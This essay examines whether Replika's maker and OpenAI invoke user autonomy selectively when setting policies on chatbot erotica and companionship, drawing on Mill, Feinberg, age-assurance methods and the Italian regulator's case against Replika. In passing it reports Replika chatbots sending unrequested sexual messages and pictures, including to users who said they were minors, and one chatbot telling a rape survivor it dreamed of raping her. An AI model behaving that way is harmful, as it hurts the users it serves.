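# User autonomy as a reason in AI adult-content and companionship policies: Replika in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025–2026

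## What would it mean to invoke user autonomy selectively?

AI companies decide whether their chatbots may write erotica, flirt with users or play a lover. One reason they give for loosening their rules on this is user autonomy, the idea that adults have the capacity and the right to direct their lives according to their own reasons. Two cases show why it is hard to tell how much autonomy influences the companies' decisions.

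Replika is an app whose chatbot acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, the US company Luka, stopped the chatbots from having sexual conversations, although about 250,000 people were paying for subscriptions that let them, among other things, make the chatbot their romantic partner. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company needed to set safety and ethical standards (Tong, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, 2023). A month later, Luka restored the old behaviour for customers who had joined before 1 February (Reuters, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*).

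In October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to get erotica from ChatGPT. He presented the change as a way to "treat adult users like adults", as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). The company put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), and the feature still had no launch date that September, according to A Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

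Replika took sexual content away from paying adults, citing safety. OpenAI promised such content in the name of freedom, then withdrew the promise. These decisions are not contradictory in themselves, because the products differ and safety and freedom are both respectable reasons. It is unclear whether concern for users' autonomy motivated anyone at either company, or whether companies invoke it when a looser rule is profitable.

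### Autonomy, and harm to oneself or to others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Philosophers usually require that a person be competent, meaning able to think rationally and control themselves, and that the desires they act on be authentic. On many accounts, a desire is authentic if the person could reflect on it and still stand by it.

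Autonomy differs from freedom because it concerns where a desire came from as well as whether someone can act on it. An addicted smoker can be free to buy cigarettes and run the rest of their life well, yet not govern themselves where cigarettes are concerned. The difference matters here because companies mostly talk about freedom. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI wants people to be able to use its tools the way they want. If an app has spent months cultivating a user's attachment, giving that user what they ask for respects their freedom but doesn't settle how far the wish was their own.

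The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, since this status protects them from other people's well-meant interference. A theory that held that lonely or infatuated people can't choose for themselves would protect hardly anyone.

The classic defence of that protection is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He applied this to the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties. In the same passage, as reprinted by the Online Library of Liberty, he calls a person's independence absolute in what merely concerns that person.

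Altman's commitment to "treat adult users like adults" resembles Mill's principle but is looser. Mill's limit on freedom is harm to others, while Altman wrote that OpenAI extends freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom", without specifying harm to whom. That wording leaves room to restrict adults for their own sake, as Altman's examples do. By default, the model should not explain how to commit suicide, though it should help an adult write a story in which a character commits suicide.

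Mill's line sorts the usual objections to sexual chatbots quite well. One objection is that children may get access to the material, but Mill expressly excluded children from his principle. Sexual images of real people, such as those users made with the chatbot Grok, harm a third party. An adult who grows dependent on an artificial lover is mainly harming themselves, if anyone, and a strict follower of Mill would support only a warning.

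### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with people for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: the act limits someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit the person affected.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard division of paternalism into soft and hard. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed or involuntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary ones. Mill's example in *On Liberty* illustrates the soft kind. A passer-by sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn them, and pulls them back. Mill argued that this does not infringe the person's liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river. If they know about the danger and still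 want to cross, a soft paternalist would let them. A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets is hard paternalism when applied to a rider who knows the accident figures and still prefers to ride without one.

Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg held preventing self-harm to be always a good reason for a criminal prohibition when the conduct is less than substantially voluntary, and never a good reason when it is voluntary. He based this view on a doctrine of personal sovereignty, which he took to be basic to liberal politics.

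The argument then depends on what counts as "substantially voluntary", which philosophers dispute. Jason Hanna's *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) criticises Feinberg's way of drawing the line and considers several others. Mill had already made an exception for children, the delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". A user deep in a romance with a chatbot might fit that description, or might simply be in an unusual kind of love. Tong reported that the Garante, the Italian data protection authority that restricted Replika in February 2023, cited media reports that the app gave "minors and emotionally fragile people" access to sexual content. A soft paternalist may protect both groups. Removing erotic conversation for every adult is harder to defend on those grounds, because it also overrides the choices of adults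 who are not emotionally fragile.

Some restrictions on sexual content are not paternalistic. A person may want to forbid erotica because they think it is wrong in itself, a position philosophers call legal moralism when it concerns the law. Altman was answering a view like this when he said that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A company that drops erotica to protect its brand does not meet the third condition for paternalism, because it is not acting for the user's good.

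There is also some doubt about the first condition, because a company that declines to sell erotica has not obviously limited anyone's liberty, any more than a bookshop does by not stocking it. Adults can go elsewhere. The doubt is weaker where people have already paid or have formed an attachment that they can't transfer to another service. A regulator, by contrast, interferes with the company for the sake of its users, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as "impure" paternalism, giving a ban on making cigarettes as an example.

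### Companion apps, general assistants and checks on age

A companion app sells its chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Kuyda described Replika to its users as "a companion in the truest sense of a word", as Motherboard reported. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is meant to help with all kinds of tasks, from coding to cooking. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". A ban on sexual content therefore changes how a partner behaves towards a companion app's customers, while in a general assistant it removes one of many kinds of text.

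Users don't keep to this division, though. Nolan cites a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy were the most common use, and describes how people protested at losing friendships and romances when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model, GPT-4o. The company behind Kuki, a chatbot built to deflect sexual and romantic messages, told Tong that they make up a quarter of the messages Kuki receives.

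Erotic roleplay, or ERP, is sexual conversation in which the chatbot plays a partner or character. The user writes what they do, and the chatbot answers in the first person (Tong quotes the line "I kiss you passionately"). Asking for an erotic short story is different, even if the text is equally explicit, because in roleplay the user is a participant and may come to feel that the chatbot is too. Companies' terms "adult content" and "erotica" can cover both.

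Any argument from adults' freedom also needs some way of telling who is an adult, and companies have three.

An **age gate** is a form that asks users for their date of birth without checking the answer. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns companies in *Age assurance methods* against using an age gate alone where the risks to children are significant, because a child can lie about their age. An advantage of age gates is that they collect very little information about users.

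**Age prediction** is software that estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18. OpenAI began rolling out a system in January 2026 that uses how long an account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers.

**Age verification** checks a person's age against evidence such as an identity document or a facial scan. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users whom the software wrongly classifies as teenagers can verify their age through an outside firm, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

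Organizations define age "verification" differently. The ICO classes facial scans as estimation, because a face shows only roughly how old someone is, and reserves "verification" for checks against documents or records such as credit card data. FPF's *Unpacking Age Assurance* (2026), a guide to these methods, also classes facial scans as estimation and notes that they are poor at telling 17 from 18. OpenAI's "verified adults" can therefore include people whom software judged to be adults from a facial scan.

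The checks also affect adults, because a company that wants to offer them more freedom in this area must first monitor them more closely or ask them for ID. FPF stresses that stronger assurance generally means more risk to privacy, and Altman conceded that asking for ID is "a privacy compromise for adults", though he considered it worthwhile. After the rollout, some adults complained that ChatGPT had mistakenly identified them as teens, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

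### Selective invocation and two explanations of it

A company invokes user autonomy selectively if it cites users' freedom only when doing so suits the company, even though that freedom is equally at stake in cases where the company doesn't mention it.

A company's appeal to user autonomy is suspect when it cites adults' right to choose while adding a feature but doesn't mention that right when removing one that adults had chosen. OpenAI gives teenagers less freedom than adults, but that isn't selective, because age is a relevant difference on almost any theory of autonomy. Restricting adults isn't selective either if the company admits what they lose, as Altman did in a small way in his remark about ID checks.

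To show that Luka or OpenAI invoked user autonomy selectively, one has to compare what that company said about one decision with what it said, or failed to say, about another. Comparing the two companies with each other would not show this, because they may hold different views.

If a company does show the pattern, there are two main ways to explain its policy. On the **principle explanation**, the policy comes from a commitment to user autonomy. People at the company think adults should decide such things for themselves, so they open the product up as far as they responsibly can. This explanation still allows for retreats, because someone who cares about autonomy has good reason to hold back a product if the age checks let children through, or if nobody yet knows whether sexual attachment to a chatbot erodes a user's ability to choose. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reports that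 OpenAI told the Financial Times it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachments before it made any decision. A believer in autonomy could say that in good faith.

On the **convenience explanation**, companies base their policies on revenue, law and reputation, and cite autonomy afterwards. Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this could bring in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex and denied that the regulator or investors had prompted the removal. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested to Nolan that OpenAI might be trying to keep its market share while winning users from niche services such as Replika. When OpenAI shelved the plan, the press reported that investors had doubted whether the commercial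 gain was worth the damage to its reputation. This explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, because people who sincerely value freedom may be more likely to think of it when it is also good for business.

Both explanations fit the outline of both cases, and both can be partly true. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* openly includes both motives. It set the aim of maximising users' autonomy, to the extent that this is "safe and feasible", and also listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the things the company must do. It also gives outside developers broad latitude, trusting that those who over-restrict their users will lose out in an open market. That policy serves both respect for users and commercial success, so nobody could tell from the policy alone which of them produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar difficulty with laws, which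 is what to call a rule that legislators passed for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough to justify it. When a company has mixed motives, it is more useful to ask how much each one contributed than to look for the single real one.

### Sincerity is one question and rightness another

Whether a company's policy is right depends on the interests of users, children and third parties, not on why the company adopted it or whether it means what it says about autonomy. Luka could have been right to remove erotic roleplay even if it did so purely to please investors, provided the feature was hurting people who could not judge the risk. OpenAI could have sincerely believed in adult freedom and still been wrong to offer erotica.

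People often confuse whether a company is sincere with whether its policy is right. A critic shows that money was involved and concludes that the policy is bad, while a defender shows that the policy is good for users and concludes that the company cares about them. Neither inference works, and the two questions require different evidence. Judging sincerity requires looking at the company's statements, their timing and what it was willing to lose. Judging the policy requires knowing how these conversations affect users and whether users made an informed choice to have them.

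A company's sincerity still has practical importance for users. Someone deciding whether to spend three years on a relationship with a chatbot, or to pay for a service because of a promised feature, has to guess how the company will act once its revenue or legal position changes. If the company allowed the relationship only because it was profitable, the user has little reason to expect the company to keep allowing it when it no longer is.

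## What did Replika sell, remove and restore in 2023?

### The product and its advertising

After a close friend died, Eugenia Kuyda built a forerunner of Replika by feeding his text messages into a chatbot so that it would write like him. Luka launched Replika in 2017 as the "AI companion who cares". According to Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023), the company later split the app into a free tier, in which the chatbot was a friend, and a Pro subscription, which let users make it a girlfriend, boyfriend, partner or spouse and gave them access to flirting, sexting and erotic roleplay. Luka told Tong in March 2023 that the subscription cost $69.99 a year and that the app had 2 million users. One in eight of them, or 250,000, were subscribers.

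Luka relied on this income. In the February 2023 podcast *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, Kuyda told Labenz and Torenberg that the company had raised only $11 million, most of a decade earlier, and had since been profitable and funded itself. She estimated that about 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. She said a minority had sexual conversations, but didn't give a percentage when Labenz asked for one.

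Luka's advertising became openly sexual in the year before the removal. Vice found ads on Instagram and TikTok that blatantly promoted the app's sexual features. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes ads seen in late 2022 that used popular meme formats to offer "NSFW pics" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual) and "hot roleplay". The chatbots also sent subscribers "spicy selfies", which were pictures of a body in lingerie, without a face.

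Replika's ads targeted lonely people. Vice wrote in February 2023 that they portrayed users as unable to form connections in the real world and implied that paying for erotic roleplay was the way to sexual fulfilment. One slogan, "chat on ANY topic", offered a kind of freedom as a product feature, and Luka did not argue that adults had a right to it.

### The complaints of January 2023

By January 2023 many users were complaining that Replika sent them sexual messages they hadn't asked for. Vice found dozens of one-star reviews in Apple's App Store from people who said the app flirted too aggressively or sent messages they wished they could turn off. One reviewer who claimed to be a minor said the app had asked them sexual questions. Such complaints went back almost two years, though many of the harshest reviews were new.

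Free users also received this material, although it was supposed to require paying for a romantic relationship. Vice's reporter tried the app for about a month. While the account was free and set to "friend", the chatbot flirted and proposed romantic roleplay several times. After the reporter paid and chose "girlfriend", it sent sexual pictures unprompted. The advances in the free tier may have been a fault in the model, or they may have worked as advertising for the paid tier. Luka and Kuyda did not answer Vice's request for comment, so at this stage the company gave no reason.

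Several of the complainants did not want Luka to remove the sexual content, which matters for the question of autonomy. A woman who had survived rape told Vice that her chatbot had said it dreamed of raping her. She later had a gentle sexual roleplay with it that meant a great deal to her. She thought sexual content should remain available to those who were interested, but "it shouldn't be a default thing". L.C. Kent, who had deleted the app after similar experiences, asked Luka to label sexual interactions clearly and let people opt in.

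These users were asking for more control over the kind of conversation they had. An opt-in setting would have protected people who didn't want sexual messages without affecting other users. A month later, Luka chose a remedy that removed that choice for both groups.

### The removal as users met it

In late January, some users began to worry that Luka would restrict romantic relationships. According to *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023), a furious blog post that collects many of the company's statements, Kuyda reassured them that the coming change was an upgrade and that "we're not taking anything away!"

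In early February the chatbots stopped going along with sexual roleplay. Vice reported that some replied "let's change the subject", and Tong quotes another as replying "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." That wording presented Luka's rule as the chatbot's own reluctance, so users who had spent years in a relationship with it felt rejected by their partner. The filters were also erratic. Vice's test chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex on a Tuesday but suggested making out the next day. The spicy selfies stopped altogether.

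Luka did not announce the removal of erotic roleplay, and PC Gamer found no patch notes or official message about it. Many users learned of the change from a Facebook group administrator, who wrote that erotic roleplay was "dead" and claimed Luka was the source. In early February, Kuyda posted on Reddit that Luka wanted to "set the bar in the ethics of companionship AI" and had added safety measures and filters "to support more types of friendship and companionship". She didn't say what the filters blocked. A user replied in an open letter that everyone was "speculating in the dark".

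Some people who had just paid for a year of Replika told Vice that they had managed to get refunds. According to giovanh, Luka did not give refunds automatically, and each customer had to dispute the purchase with Apple.

In the company's first direct statement about sex, a spokesperson at its public relations firm told Futurism, "We don’t offer sexual interactions and will never do so." The promise never to offer them could be read as a new policy, but the claim that Replika didn't offer them was true only because Luka had just switched the feature off.

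On 12 February Kuyda told users that the filters were permanent. She wrote that they were necessary to keep Replika "a safe and secure platform for everyone", and that Luka could not offer both a companion that helps people feel better and access to "unfiltered models". Her main reason was safety, and her secondary reason was users' wellbeing. She did not mention that adults had chosen these conversations, even as a consideration that safety outweighed.

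### The reasons Kuyda gave

Kuyda explained the decision most fully in her second conversation with Labenz and Torenberg, recorded after the protests began. (The speakers' names are mostly swapped in the published transcript.) She gave two reasons.

One was control over what the chatbot might write. In Replika's early years, she said, about 90% of the conversation came from scripts and from models that picked among prepared replies. By 2023, about 90% came from generative models, which could produce "all sorts of content". Luka therefore wanted to be cautious until it knew how to make such experiences safer. She made the same point in remarks reported in The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, adding that somebody would probably solve the problem one day.

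This is a respectable reason, and it would explain how the company could tolerate sexual chat in 2018 and stop it in 2023, but it is vague. Kuyda did not tell Labenz how erotic roleplay had harmed the adults who wanted it, or why the risk justified removing it for everyone. The app had better-documented problems with users who didn't want erotic roleplay.

Her other reason was the kind of product she wanted to run. She said that her grandmother couldn't discuss her grandchildren in the same app where someone else was having adult conversations, and that Replika could not be a "Swiss knife". She thought sexual use would gradually turn the app into something other than what she had set out to build. She said she wasn't judging anyone and thought some people should build products for sexual use.

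Labenz asked whether this pull worked through the data, so that one person's sexual conversations changed how the chatbot treated other people. That would have been a strong argument, because it turns a private choice into a possible harm to others, the kind of reason Mill accepts for restricting it. It was also plausible, since Replika explained in a blog post on safety that it used people's upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune its model. But Kuyda didn't take up the suggestion and answered that different kinds of users wanted to be kept apart, which is a reason to have two apps or two settings.

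Kuyda described the new limit to Labenz as the "PG-13 zone" and to Tong as "PG-13 romance". PG-13 is an American film rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. It is a strange standard for a service officially closed to anyone under 18, because it limits adults to what young teenagers may watch. If Kuyda doubted that her age gate kept minors out, better age checks would have addressed the problem more directly. The Garante had complained in early February that sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender.

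Luka already had gentler ways of steering people. Kuyda told Labenz that she disliked how much some users wrote to their chatbots, so after 50 messages the chatbot would appear tired and users would stop earning points. They could continue if they needed to, and she said "we're not going to stop it". She also described a new setting that let users switch between Luka's own language model and GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, saying "you can decide for yourself what you want to use".

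In an open letter that giovanh reprints, users asked why Luka could not add a switch for intimacy if people could switch between models, and why the filters blocked affection but let violence and drug use through. Luka may have had good technical reasons, since a switch does not make a model's sexual output more predictable. But Kuyda spoke readily of users deciding for themselves about language models, and never did so about sex.

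In its safety post, Replika also leaves autonomy out of the values that guide its ethical decisions, which it lists as safety, fairness, integrity, honesty and truthfulness. Luka hardly invoked autonomy at all in this dispute, so it is a poor example of a company that invokes autonomy selectively, at least in the strict sense.

### Whether Luka had promised adult content

Kuyda's account depends on the claim that customers, not Luka, introduced sexual use to Replika. "We never promised any adult content," she told Tong. She said customers had learned to use the models for conversations that the app "wasn't originally built for". She told Labenz that Luka had never built features for such conversations or promoted the app that way.

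This contradicts Rodichev's claim that the company emphasized sexual content to bring in subscriptions. Rodichev, who had worked at Replika for seven years, called sexting and roleplay part of the business model. But he was by then running another chatbot company, Ex-human, so he was not a disinterested witness, and neither was Kuyda.

The two accounts agree more about the early years than the dispute suggests. Kuyda told Labenz that Luka forbade sexual use when it first noticed it, around 2018, but relented because users wrote in with "heartbreaking stories". Some had disabilities that kept them from having relationships, and others had lost a partner and were not ready for intimacy with another person. She said this was well before Luka started charging for the app. If so, Luka's original decision to allow erotic roleplay was not about money. By her account, Luka allowed it because the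 conversations seemed to help people, not out of respect for their autonomy.

The evidence supports Rodichev's claim about what happened later. Luka charged for romance, sent paying users pictures in lingerie, and bought ads for "hot roleplay". Those ads seem to have promised adult content.

Kuyda replied that Luka had only briefly run ads for NSFW pictures, to go with a short-lived experiment in sending "hot selfies", and that she did not consider the pictures sexual because the figures were not fully naked. That defence is weak because, as Vice pointed out, Apple is strict about nudity and can expel apps that contain it, so Luka may have put the figures in lingerie only to stay in the App Store. A company representative told PC Gamer that a single ad focused on romance had run for less than two weeks. PC Gamer thought this played down the number and reach of the ads, and noticed that even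 after the removal the app quickly prompted new users to pay for romantic selfies.

Kuyda had better evidence about Luka's wider plans. She told Labenz that the company had spent its time on things like the chatbot's memory, a shop for changing its appearance, and mental wellness exercises written with clinical psychologists. She argued that a company that wanted to sell a sex bot would not have needed a team of 100 people. This shows that sex was never the whole product, but it doesn't rule out that Luka was selling it.

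She also said that the removal had caused a "small revenue dip", and that Luka would be "printing money" if it went in the adult direction. If that is right, Luka gave up revenue, which counts against the view that companies simply do whatever sells the most subscriptions. Luka could still have had other commercial reasons for the removal. Andrew Artz, an investor, told Tong that many leading venture capital firms avoid "vice" industries to protect their reputations, though Kuyda denied any pressure from investors.

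### The return for legacy users

On 24 March 2023, six weeks after calling the filters permanent, Kuyda announced that people who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the January version of the chatbot in the app's settings. In the announcement, reported by Motherboard, she wrote that "a common thread in all your stories" was that the chatbot's personality had gone after the update, and with it a unique relationship. She said the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many people.

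Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* quotes the rest of her reasoning. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

Kuyda's reason for restoring the feature was the wellbeing of users her company had hurt. This explains the cut-off date well, since someone who joined in March had not lost the companion they had in January. Respect for autonomy would have led to a different rule. An adult who signed up on 2 February could not have an erotic conversation, despite being as able to choose one as an adult who had signed up on 31 January.

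Still, the restoration let legacy users choose whether to switch back, which was close to what Kent and others had asked for in January. Kuyda presented the setting as a way of making amends. Luka could also have presented it as letting adults decide for themselves, which would have been popular with its angriest customers.

The restoration is also hard to reconcile with Kuyda's claim in February that it was impossible to run a safe companion app with unfiltered models. In March Luka gave those models back to its longest-standing users, including the people most attached to their chatbots, without explaining what had made the models safer. Luka may have found that the sudden removal harmed these users more than the models did, and that this was not true of newcomers. That would be a reasonable judgement, but Kuyda did not give it as the reason.

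Luka tried to avoid admitting that it had brought back erotic roleplay. Kuyda told Business Insider that the company was restoring "version history", and that Replika would "continue to not support any erotic content" because that was not the app's focus. On 30 March Business Insider corrected its story, which had said that Replika had restored erotic roleplay. But Motherboard and *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* both said that it had, and the January version did allow it. Luka's wording let it satisfy its old customers while officially keeping its new policy. It also meant that Luka could hardly defend in public those customers' right to choose something it said it did not support.

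The arrangement lasted. In early 2024 the Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a consumer review, still described the sexual content as available to legacy users only.

### Blush, and marrying a chatbot

In her March announcement Kuyda also said that Luka would develop a separate app for romance, with advice from relationship experts and psychologists on what was "most beneficial for mental wellness". By July the company had created Blush, a spinoff for people who wanted a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). Blush was consistent with Kuyda's argument that different uses need different products, but less so with her statement to Labenz in February that she didn't want to go into adult products and wasn't interested in the money.

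Whatever the motive, Blush gave adults who had missed the cut-off another option. Kuyda again justified it by its benefits, telling a conference that July that romance with an AI could be "a great stepping stone" to relationships with people. She also said that intimacy is going to be part of a close emotional relationship and that "it's very hard to draw the line", though she had imposed one on every user overnight five months earlier.

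At the same conference she gave a more commercial account of the removal than she had in February. Kahn reports her saying that the change had been necessary to make the chatbots safe and commercially acceptable for the majority of users. Her posts to users had not cited commercial reasons alongside safety, but the two accounts are consistent, because she had always said that sexual use might alienate other customers. Replika now claimed 500,000 paying subscribers, twice the figure that Luka had given Tong in March. If the two figures count the same thing, losing some of the people who came for sex had not limited the business's growth for long.

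By 2024 Kuyda was defending romantic attachment to chatbots more openly. In The Star's *Replika CEO* (2024), she argued against judging people who look for companionship, romance or sex from an AI. Tangermann's *Replika CEO* reports that when The Verge asked her whether people should accept that some users marry their chatbots, she said it was fine "as long as it's making you happier in the long run". By this she meant that the person should be less lonely and feel more connected to other people. For many users, she said, it was a fantasy that they played out for a while and then dropped.

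Kuyda approves of "marrying" a chatbot only as long as the relationship does the person good, though her answer sounds like a defence of people's freedom to live as they like. She doesn't say who should judge that. Someone committed to autonomy would leave the choice to the adult concerned, even one who will be no happier for it. Kuyda's standard would support a company that encourages such relationships when its surveys show people feeling better, and also one that ends them when the surveys no longer show this. Luka applied much the same standard when it allowed erotic roleplay in 2018 and restored it in 2023.

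Kuyda told The Verge in the same interview that Replika was moving away from even talking about romance and was "definitely not building romance-based chatbots". She later objected to outside control of companies, telling Rödder (2026) in an interview for *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* that industry standards, not lawmakers, should guide how AI therapy apps develop.

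## Did the Italian regulator cause the removal?

The Garante acted against Replika on 2 February 2023, around the time users found that their chatbots no longer went along with sexual roleplay. Kuyda said the two events were unconnected. The letters Luka sent the Garante over the following months make her claim hard to accept in full, but they don't prove that the Garante caused the removal.

### What the Garante ordered

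The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on how organisations may collect and use information about people. Its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), temporarily limited Luka's processing of personal data from users in Italy. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so in practice Luka had to close Replika to users in Italy. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone, under a procedure for cases too urgent to wait for the full board.

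The Garante had read press reports about tests of the app and thought the tests showed risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. It then established that the app did not check users' ages at sign-up, and that the chatbot carried on even when a user said outright that they were under age. It also cited app-store reviews from people who complained of sexually inappropriate messages.

The Garante's grounds combined data law and child protection. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's data. The Garante argued that Luka also had no legal basis for using that data, because children in Italy cannot enter into a contract for such a service. The Garante listed breaches of the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, children's consent, sensitive data and protective design.

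One argument in the order also applied to adults. Luka presented Replika as a way to improve one's mood, calm anxiety and look for love, and the Garante thought that features that affect mood could increase the risk to vulnerable users. This resembles the soft paternalist's worry about choices that are not fully voluntary. But the Garante did not say who counted as vulnerable or ask Luka to identify vulnerable adult users.

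The age rules for Replika were inconsistent. The app stores rated it as suitable for people over 17, while Luka's terms of service of September 2022 banned children under 13 and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The terms therefore allowed a 15-year-old with a parent's permission to use an app that Luka had advertised with "hot roleplay". Luka issued new terms on 7 February, five days after the order, and later told the Garante that the minimum age was 18.

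Because Luka could not tell minors from adults, the Garante extended the limitation to everyone in Italy, so Italian adults lost the whole service, including the parts nobody had complained about. The order did not require Luka to end erotic roleplay, in Italy or anywhere else. Luka only had to block access from Italy, and on 3 March it reported that it had done so in the app and on its website.

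Luka had good reason to take the order seriously. Ignoring it was a criminal offence, and *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* put the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. €20 million was roughly a year's subscription income for a company of Luka's size.

### What Luka told the press and what it told the regulator

On 18 March 2023, Tong reported that Kuyda said the decision to clean up the app had nothing to do with the Italian ban or investor pressure. Thirteen days later, Luka wrote to the Garante asking it to lift the block.

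The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that closed the case, summarises this letter and several others. According to the summary of the letter of 31 March, Luka said that "with specific reference to the Garante's decision" it had blocked Italy, put an age gate on its registration pages, updated its privacy policy and restricted sexual conversations to users active at 1 February 2023.

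Kuyda had announced the same arrangement to users a week earlier as a way of giving them their partners back, but the regulator heard it described as a restriction. The two descriptions suggest opposite purposes, though both are accurate, since the rule allowed more than Luka had allowed in mid-February and less than it had allowed in January.

The press got a third version, in which Replika still did not support erotic content. Business Insider corrected its story to reflect this on 30 March. The next day, Luka told the Garante that existing users could have sexual conversations.

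The letter of 31 March doesn't strictly contradict Kuyda's denial. She was talking about the decision in early February to remove erotic roleplay for everyone, while the letter described the rules at the end of March. A company can change a product for its own reasons and later mention the change to a regulator whose permission it needs, because it might help. It is also possible that the Garante itself grouped the items under that heading when summarising the letter.

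The March arrangement was nearly backwards as a way of protecting children. It let users who had joined when Luka did not check anyone's age keep access to sexual conversations, but refused them to new users, who had to pass an age gate. The rule makes much more sense as an apology to angry customers, which is how Kuyda had presented it to them. Her announcement to users is therefore a more believable account of the reason for the arrangement than the letter.

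Luka's earlier letter, of 3 March, gives her denial a little support. Erotic roleplay had been gone for about a month by then, and if Luka had removed it to satisfy the Garante, it had an obvious reason to say so in the letter. According to the Garante's summary, Luka reported only that it had blocked access from Italy and started work on age checks, its data protection documents and "processes for moderating inappropriate content". That last phrase might refer to the new filters, and the summary may have left things out, so the omission is weak evidence.

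The regulator's influence is clearer in Italy. After a hearing on 31 May, Luka wrote on 14 June that it would block sexual conversations for users in Italy once the service reopened. It planned to offer them a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content. Legacy users in Italy would therefore not have got their old partners back, despite Kuyda's announcement in March.

The Garante did not insist on this. On 22 June it agreed to suspend the block on six conditions:

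- an updated privacy policy, shown to users before they register;
- an age gate on all registration pages;
- a "cooling-off period", so that a minor whom the age gate had turned away could not simply enter another date of birth;
- an easy way for users to exercise their data rights;
- a plan for keeping out people under 18;
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate content.

None of these conditions prevented adults from having sexual conversations with the chatbot. Luka had offered more than the Garante eventually demanded, perhaps because it had little to lose. In another letter, it had described its Italian users as a minimal portion of the total.

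Luka did not argue in any of its letters, as the Garante summarises them, that adults were entitled to choose these conversations. It cited users' choices only when discussing sensitive data, which under the GDPR includes information about a person's sex life. Luka claimed that users gave explicit consent to the processing of such information by volunteering it to the chatbot. It therefore cited users' choices to defend its own use of their data, while agreeing to give up the conversations in which they had disclosed it. This contrast is weak evidence of how Luka regarded user choice, because a company that handles such data in the EU needs a legal justification, and explicit consent is a standard one.

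### Paywalls and payment cards

On 8 May Luka answered a long list of questions from the Garante. The company said that its mobile app already had an age gate before the February order, and that all adult content was behind a paywall, where minors could not reach it.

The Garante rejected the claim about the age gate. It found that on 2 February Luka had no way of checking users' ages, either at registration or during use, and that Luka introduced one only after the order. The Garante did not directly address the claim about the paywall, but it found that minors had been at risk of receiving sexually explicit replies.

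The paywall didn't block all romantic messages in January, when Vice's reporter received romantic advances on a free account. Luka may have fixed this by May, but its letter doesn't make clear which period it was describing.

In the June letter, Luka also presented the paywall as an additional age check in line with market standards, since customers would have to enter their payment card details to get the romantic version. A card is some evidence of age, but teenagers can have debit or prepaid cards, and a child can borrow a parent's card. The check required nothing from customers beyond paying for romance, which Luka would have charged for anyway, so the offer is little evidence of how much trouble the company was willing to take to keep minors out.

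The Garante's demands were modest at this stage. It required an age gate, but only a plan for stronger measures. It also suggested software that would analyse users' language for signs that they were under 18.

### Weighing the possible causes

The dates alone don't show whether the order caused the removal. Accounts place the removal in early February, without an exact day. In March, Luka announced a cut-off of 1 February for legacy users, the day before the Garante's order. If Luka switched on the filters on 1 February, the order came too late to be the cause. But Luka may have chosen that date because it was the last day before the order.

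In late January, Kuyda reassured users that Luka was not taking anything away. If Luka had already decided to remove erotic roleplay, this was misleading. If it hadn't, it made the decision within about a week of the Italian order, which makes a connection more likely. She may have meant only the planned upgrade of the language model, with the filters as a separate project. In that case her statement was true but left out what users most wanted to know.

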